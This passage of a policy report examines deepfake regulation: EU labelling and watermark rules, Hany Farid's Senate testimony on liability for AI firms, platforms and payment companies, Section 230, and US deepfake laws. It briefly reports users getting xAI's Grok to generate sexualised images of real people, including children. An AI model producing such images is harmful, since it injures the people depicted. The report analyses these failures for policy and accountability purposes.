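Farid suggested to Schatz that the US government could require labels on AI-generated content without judging whether the content was good or bad. Brookman pointed to a California law that requires large generative AI services to embed hidden provenance data and provide tools for reading it. The European Union's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated or altered content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

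The makers of AI systems must add the machine-readable marks, and those who use the systems to publish deepfakes must label them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and nobody has to label older content, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me?*. It is therefore too early to judge how well companies are complying.

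A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the duty, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by early August. Its technical advice closely resembles Farid's three-part credential. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* describes an early draft that treated no single marking technique as sufficient. In the final version, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark are the two main measures, and fingerprinting or logging is optional, according to an interpretation by IPTC, a media standards body, in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A company can therefore follow the code without fingerprinting, which Farid relied on to restore a credential after the other two parts were attacked.

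Signatories also agree to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's content. According to IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), their terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. These commitments may change how companies handle files but are unlikely to deter fraudsters.

Experts interviewed shortly before the EU's requirement to label deepfakes took effect worried that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) accepts that the rules can improve transparency but argues that they can't by themselves deal with foreign interference and political division.

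Mike Masnick objects to the aim itself in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He wrote it after Anthropic explained how it watermarks text from its Claude models, as Google already appeared to do with Gemini. A text watermark makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Software with the right key can find that pattern in a long enough passage, although later editing may remove it. Masnick fears people will use these marks to accuse anyone who had AI help with editing, because a mark shows that someone used AI but not how.

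That objection is strong for text and has some force for images too, since a mark can't show whether an image was lightly retouched or wholly invented unless the explanatory metadata survives. Masnick's other claim, that deepfakes haven't become much of a problem, is harder to accept. The evidence of harm is thin for attempts to fool the public, which he mainly has in mind, but sexual deepfakes and the thefts Farid described have harmed identifiable people.

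### Farid's statements in 2026

In 2024 Farid told senators that he was "pretty good" at spotting fakes by eye but that it was getting very hard. By June 2026 he had begun to fail his own tests, according to a New York Times profile summarised in PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. The Orcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling* reproduces a passage of the profile in which he described mentally tracing the shadows in every image he saw and predicted that human vision would be useless for spotting fakes "within a year or two".

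Farid told a class at Berkeley that he was still confident in his investigations, but each took time, and he now put the half-life of an average post at under 90 seconds. After 20 minutes, he said, it was basically over. In July he also said that deepfakes were evading some of the tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). This weakens his 2024 assurance that investigators would work it out if they had enough time, though it doesn't mean that every forensic method has failed.

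In October he estimated that half of the widely viewed content on the internet was fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). The estimate can't replace the 1 per cent in the worked example, because the most viewed posts are a small and unusual part of all uploads. But if the estimate is right, a detector would produce far fewer false alarms per correct flag on popular posts than on uploads as a whole.

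Farid left Berkeley in 2026 after seven years and returned to Dartmouth, according to his faculty page, Dartmouth College's *Hany Farid*.

### Farid's company ties

Farid has had ties to both provenance and detection organisations. He disclosed a paid advisory role at Truepic in a footnote to his September 2019 statement, and he has also advised the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard. He co-founded the detection company GetReal Labs, now GetReal Security.

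Farid's printed statement for the hearing of 19 November 2024 mentions none of these ties. Its biography lists his academic posts, degrees and fellowships. The statement recommends the C2PA standard. When answering questions, Farid twice referred senators to Truepic's work but didn't say whether he still advised the company.

Farid disclosed that he had co-founded GetReal Labs in his written answers, which were due by 17 December 2024. Cantwell had asked what technologies could help people identify fake voices, and Farid named the company as one working to deploy them. In the same answers, he called C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative leaders in provenance but did not mention his role as an adviser to the initiative.

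## Responsibility of AI companies, platforms and payment firms

Watermarks and credentials only help when companies choose to add them. Farid wanted to make abuse expensive for the companies that don't. He told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in 2024 that people who make sexual deepfakes or scam videos rely on many businesses. A developer supplies the tool, a search engine leads people to it, a card company takes the payment and a social network spreads the result. Farid argued that these businesses do little because failing to stop abuse is profitable, and that "we have to make it bad for business."

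### Researchers and toolmakers

Farid wanted peer reviewers to consider ethical and safety risks before a paper appears, and researchers to weigh the benefits of releasing code openly against its possible misuse. He also wanted universities to make mathematics and engineering students study more ethics, history and philosophy. He cited pix2pix, the program behind DeepNude, and wrote that its creators "could and should have foreseen" the misuse. That is a demanding standard for such a general method. A reviewer could have raised the question, but reviewers can only delay publication, and authors can still post their code online.

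Farid asked companies that run image and video generators to filter at two points. A language model checks each user's request for signs of NCII, CSAM or other illegal content. If a harmful request gets through, a second model that interprets images checks the result. These filters can recognise nudity but can't tell whether the person shown agreed to it, so a cautious company would have to refuse all sexual images of real people.

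Farid accepted that filters fail, so he also wanted companies that run generators to adopt "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which banks use to verify their clients' identities. Users would no longer be anonymous, and the companies could help investigators find them. This would be more useful against strangers than against classmates. At Westfield High School, for example, administrators knew which boys were involved and still punished them lightly. Professional fraudsters can also evade identity checks by using stolen identities.

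Farid told Senator Klobuchar that a company is "on the hook" if it lets anyone clone a voice just by ticking a box to claim permission. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports suggested requiring the person whose voice is being cloned to read a script aloud to show consent. His organisation was evaluating voice-cloning companies and had found that many had few or no such protections.

Brookman wanted the strictest duties for tools that people use mostly to do harm. He thought developers of general-purpose AI should also do more, but said anticipating every misuse would be harder for them and might block good uses. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which would write 20 fake restaurant reviews on request. In his written answers, Farid proposed a broader test that would hold AI companies responsible for harms they "knew or should have known" their products were causing.

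### Platforms, advertisers and payment firms

Farid asked social media companies to build a shared database of identified nonconsensual intimate images, as they had for child sexual abuse material and terrorist material. Once one company had identified an image, the others could block copies. Part of this already existed. A letter in the hearing record from Microsoft and two non-profit groups describes StopNCII.org, a service that helps people keep their intimate images from spreading. Microsoft had given it a version of PhotoDNA and was testing the service's database as a way to keep such images out of Bing's search results.

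A shared database can't stop the first upload, and only someone who has a copy of the image can add it. Dorota Mani told the senators that her family had never seen the fake picture of her daughter.

Farid called advertisers the real customers of social media and wanted them to refuse to run ads beside child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery or violence. That would put pressure on a large social network, but not on a site that sells subscriptions.

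Farid asked Visa, Mastercard and PayPal not to serve businesses that mainly host or produce NCII or other illegal and harmful content. He noted that payment companies had brought about change before by withdrawing service from Pornhub over CSAM and NCII, and from Backpage over sex trafficking. Payment firms can act quickly because they don't have to win a lawsuit first, but this also means they can ruin a lawful business without giving it a hearing. A banned business can also switch to cryptocurrency, though it would probably lose customers.

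Farid called the role of hosting and network companies "more fraught". His example was Cloudflare, which at first refused to drop the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer after the violence in Charlottesville in 2017, then closed its account. He accepted that such groups would move elsewhere online, but wanted the internet to be less welcoming to them.

### Farid's answer to Senator Sullivan

Senator Dan Sullivan worried that spreading responsibility too widely would deter nobody, and asked who should be held accountable. Farid's answer depended on the content. For child sexual abuse material, he said the perpetrator, the AI company and the company hosting the material should all go to jail.

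Farid didn't think a 12-year-old who had been handed a tool for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) should go to jail, though he thought there should be consequences. He placed more of the blame on whoever built the tool and advertised it for removing women's clothes, the card companies that let people pay for it, and the search engines that helped children find it. For fraud, he also blamed social media platforms, because their algorithms promote scams that make the platforms money.

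Farid's answer on CSAM is too simple as a legal rule, because criminal liability normally depends on what a company or its employees knew. His "knew or should have known" test is better suited to civil lawsuits. A company that advertises an undressing app would clearly fail that test, but the developer of a general photo editor that one customer misuses would be a much harder case.

Farid had also written that existing laws should be sufficient for CSAM and fraud. He blamed the failures on overstretched police and inaction by platforms, and thought the law had fallen behind on NCII.

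### How Section 230 works

Section 230 was a response to two court decisions, as Danielle Citron explained in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2021), the printed record of the October 2019 hearing. Together they meant that an online service that ignored its users' posts was safer from lawsuits than one that tried to moderate them. Congress wanted to remove that penalty, so it gave services two protections:

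- Courts can't treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.
- Services can remove material they consider objectionable, as long as they act in good faith.

Neither protection covers federal crimes or content that the company creates. Jennifer Bennett, an appellate lawyer, gave the U.S. Senate two examples in March 2023. If a Facebook user falsely calls her a murderer, a defamation claim against Facebook would treat the company as a publisher, so Section 230 blocks the claim. But a housing website that makes landlords choose which races they will accept has no protection, because it helped create the unlawful part of the listing.

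By that reasoning, a company whose software generates a fake nude has a weak claim to Section 230 protection, although it could argue that the user who wrote the prompt is responsible for the image. A social network where someone posts the image has a much stronger claim. Changing Section 230 would therefore probably matter more for platforms than for companies that make the software.

### What Farid wanted changed

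At the October 2019 hearing, Farid said that Section 230 protection should be "a privilege, not a right". A company would have to show that it moderated content reasonably, under clear and consistent rules. Citron had proposed the same condition. In her version, a court would look at a company's practices as a whole, so the company wouldn't lose protection over one missed post.

Farid thought platforms left up far too much. He contrasted their mistaken removals with the 45 million pieces of content reported to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material the previous year. He gave no figure for mistaken removals, so the comparison doesn't show how many a stricter rule would cause.

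He also argued that companies often had the technology but didn't enforce their own policies. When a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi spread in 2019, YouTube removed it, Facebook knew it was fake but left it up, and Twitter did not respond.

In March 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, he proposed a different change, based on *Lemmon v. Snap*. The case concerned three Wisconsin teenagers who died in a car crash in 2017 while using a Snapchat filter to record their speed of 123 miles an hour. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 didn't block the parents' lawsuit, because they were suing over the app's design, not over anything a user had posted. Farid wanted Congress to make clear that the law protects companies only for hosting other people's content, and not for features such as YouTube's recommendations, which he said led to 70 per cent of the videos watched there.

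Under the 2019 proposal, a platform that moderated badly could be sued over its users' posts. Under the 2023 proposal, platforms would keep their protection for those posts but could be sued over features they had designed. In his 2024 statement, Farid asks for "some liability" to encourage safer design but does not choose between the two proposals.

### Over-removal and anonymity

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that platforms already remove a lot of lawful speech. When Tumblr banned adult content in 2018, its filter flagged the images it had published as examples of what it would still allow. Platforms have also flagged videos from an archive documenting war atrocities. McSherry expected more liability to lead platforms to remove more lawful speech, because removing a post costs less than paying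 lawyers to defend it. If companies had to act on every complaint, people could also silence someone by flooding a platform with them.

Farid's own evidence supports part of her case. He said Facebook's best system for telling broccoli from marijuana was wrong about one time in ten, and that identifying extremism or disinformation was surely harder. If he was right, a legal duty to remove more content would also lead platforms to remove many posts wrongly. The objection is weaker for fake sexual images, because a platform doesn't have to judge whether they are true, and few people would miss an image removed by mistake.

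Katherine Oyama of Google said that YouTube had removed more than 9 million videos in three months, and that software had flagged 87 per cent of them first. She argued that Section 230 made this possible by protecting Google from lawsuits over removals. Her figures show that Google moderates a great deal, but they do not measure how often it makes mistakes.

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, defended anonymity. Reddit doesn't ask for real names, and he said people there discuss addiction and the strains of parenthood, which they wouldn't do under their own names. Farid's KYC proposal covered AI generators, not discussion forums, so it wouldn't directly affect those conversations. But it would affect someone who uses a generator to mock an employer or a government, and a list of customers' names could leak.

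Another legal problem is that compulsory scanning could make some offenders harder to convict, even if it finds more abuse. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Aylo, Pornhub's owner, over claims that it had done little to block CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) that the settlement put CSAM prosecutions at risk. US courts generally accept evidence that a company finds in a voluntary search. If the government forces a company to search, a defendant can argue that the company was acting as a government agent and needed a warrant.

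### Innovation and small companies

Farid told senators in 2024 that people who say reasonable guardrails will destroy innovation are "self-serving" and blind or indifferent to the harm. Google and Reddit had a financial interest in the status quo, but that doesn't make their argument wrong, and others without their business interests made it too. McSherry told the House that Facebook and Google could afford to spend millions on moderation and lawsuits but smaller rivals couldn't. Andrew Sullivan of the non-profit Internet Society warned the U.S. Senate in 2023 against rules that only the richest companies could afford to follow.

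Many of these costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A start-up might have to pay for lawyers, moderators and identity checks before it has any income. The rules could then protect the large companies that Farid accuses of neglecting safety. It would also be hard to measure how many services never launched because of the rules.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who testified with Farid in 2023, replied that newspapers and television companies can be sued and have not collapsed. But their editors choose what to publish, while a platform may receive millions of posts before anyone looks at them.

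Farid had accepted much of this argument at a 2019 hearing. He warned that regulation could make the industry "even more monopolistic" and suggested exempting small platforms. But some of the worst services are small. Citron testified at the same hearing about four websites whose whole business was deepfake sex videos.

She also described a man whose impersonator used dating apps to send strangers to his home. Grindr did nothing after about 50 complaints, while Scruff, a smaller app, promptly banned the impersonator. Brookman's test, based on what people mostly use a tool for, is a better basis for exemptions than company size because it would exempt a small forum but not a small undressing service.

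### Open models and Grok

Farid's requests to toolmakers assume that a company controls access to its model. But people who run an open model on their own computers can remove its filters and don't need an account that could reveal their identity.

Farid wrote that Google had initially held back its image generator and OpenAI had let only a few thousand people use its own, but Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with no safeguards. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said it was up to users whether they behaved ethically and legally. Farid called this naive, cynical or indifferent. He conceded that such releases had made Google's and OpenAI's caution "largely irrelevant", leaving society "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator".

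Open models seriously limit what filters and know-your-customer (KYC) checks can do, but they strengthen the case for action by payment firms, search engines and platforms. Someone selling an undressing app to teenagers usually needs a card company and a search engine, even though someone using an open model at home needs neither. Platforms can also remove an image regardless of which model made it. None of the businesses Farid lists can do much about a person who makes an image at home and never shares it.

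Farid said that Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, had followed a similar course to Stable Diffusion. His 2024 examples were mostly absurd, such as Kamala Harris embracing Donald Trump, though he mentioned more dangerous ones. Around the start of 2026, according to Techdirt, users could get Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent, such as pictures of them in bikinis. Musk eventually said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Police arrested several people for using it to make CSAM, in some cases after reports from X, Musk's social network. Victims sued xAI, and the company also sued a user.

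xAI ran the service and could have checked both requests and results, so open release can't explain this failure. The case supports Farid's call for filters. The arrests also show that a company can help identify offenders, but only after they have made the images. Musk blamed users, taking much the same position as Mostaque. The lawsuits against xAI will test whether courts also hold the company responsible.

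### Federal deepfake laws

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the bill in July 2024, four months before Farid's hearing, but his written statement doesn't mention it. Mani supported the bill at the hearing. She described another family that had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove fake images of their daughter. The company removed them within about a day once Senator Ted Cruz intervened.

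The NO FAKES Act would cover many more kinds of deepfake. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), but both chambers still had to pass it.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act, as approved in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Intimate images, real or fake, published without consent | Unauthorised deepfakes of a person's voice or appearance |
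| Person who shares it | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor | Financial penalties |
| Platform | Must remove an image and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request | Must make a good-faith effort to remove it, with penalties of up to $750,000 per work |
| Toolmaker | No duty | Can't offer a tool designed primarily to make unauthorised deepfakes |
| Mistaken removal | No formal way for the poster to object | The poster can file a counter-notice |

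The TAKE IT DOWN Act puts responsibility on the person who shares an image and the platform that hosts it. It places no duties on the advertisers and card companies on Farid's list. It also doesn't ban making a fake nude and keeping it private.

Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and that month the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The agency advises victims to report any platform that misses the 48-hour deadline, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). McSherry's concern about false complaints applies here, because a platform risks a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but not for removing a lawful one in good faith.

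The NO FAKES Act is closer to what Farid wanted because it also covers toolmakers. It has exceptions for parody, news and documentaries, but Cruz and three other senators had concerns, mostly about free speech. NetChoice, an industry group, said the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful content. Roll Call reports that TikTok and YouTube supported the bill.

### State laws and the courts

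Farid wrote in November 2024 that new election-deepfake laws in Minnesota and California would soon face First Amendment challenges. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, had already sued both states on those grounds, and on 2 October a federal judge had blocked most of a California law against spreading deceptive election content. In August 2025 the same judge struck that law down on free-speech grounds. He also ruled that Section 230 overrode a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes.

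In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to suspend the state's election law. The judge based the decision on whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue and how long they had waited, so it didn't settle whether the law was constitutional.

Minnesota has since passed a separate ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick strongly criticises both xAI and undressing apps but argues that the ban is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The California rulings support Farid's warning that regulating political speech is "legally fraught", but they have little bearing on intimate images, which raise different privacy and free-speech questions.

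### Attempts to change Section 230

Farid wrote in 2024 that Congress had repeatedly tried and failed to update Section 230. That May, a House subcommittee had held a hearing on a proposal to let it expire. At the hearing, Representative Frank Pallone said that courts and state legislatures were already chipping away at the law and that Congress shouldn't wait for the courts, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on Proposal to Sunset Section 230*.

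Senators later held a hearing on the first 30 years of Section 230. One witness, Keller, called the law "not sacrosanct" but had not yet seen a better option, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. Another said that if Congress did change the law, protection should depend on meeting other standards, such as privacy and transparency. Farid's 2019 idea was similar, but his condition was reasonable moderation.

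His 2023 argument about product design has had more success outside Congress. *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (Davy, September 2026) describes Meta's settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, who had accused the company of knowingly hooking children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement shows that claims about how a platform works can cost a company billions, though the case wasn't about deepfakes and a settlement doesn't set a legal precedent.

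The same month, the FTC asked for public comment on whether to extend its impersonation rule to advertising systems that help scammers. The change would address Farid's complaint to Sullivan that platforms earn money by promoting fraud.
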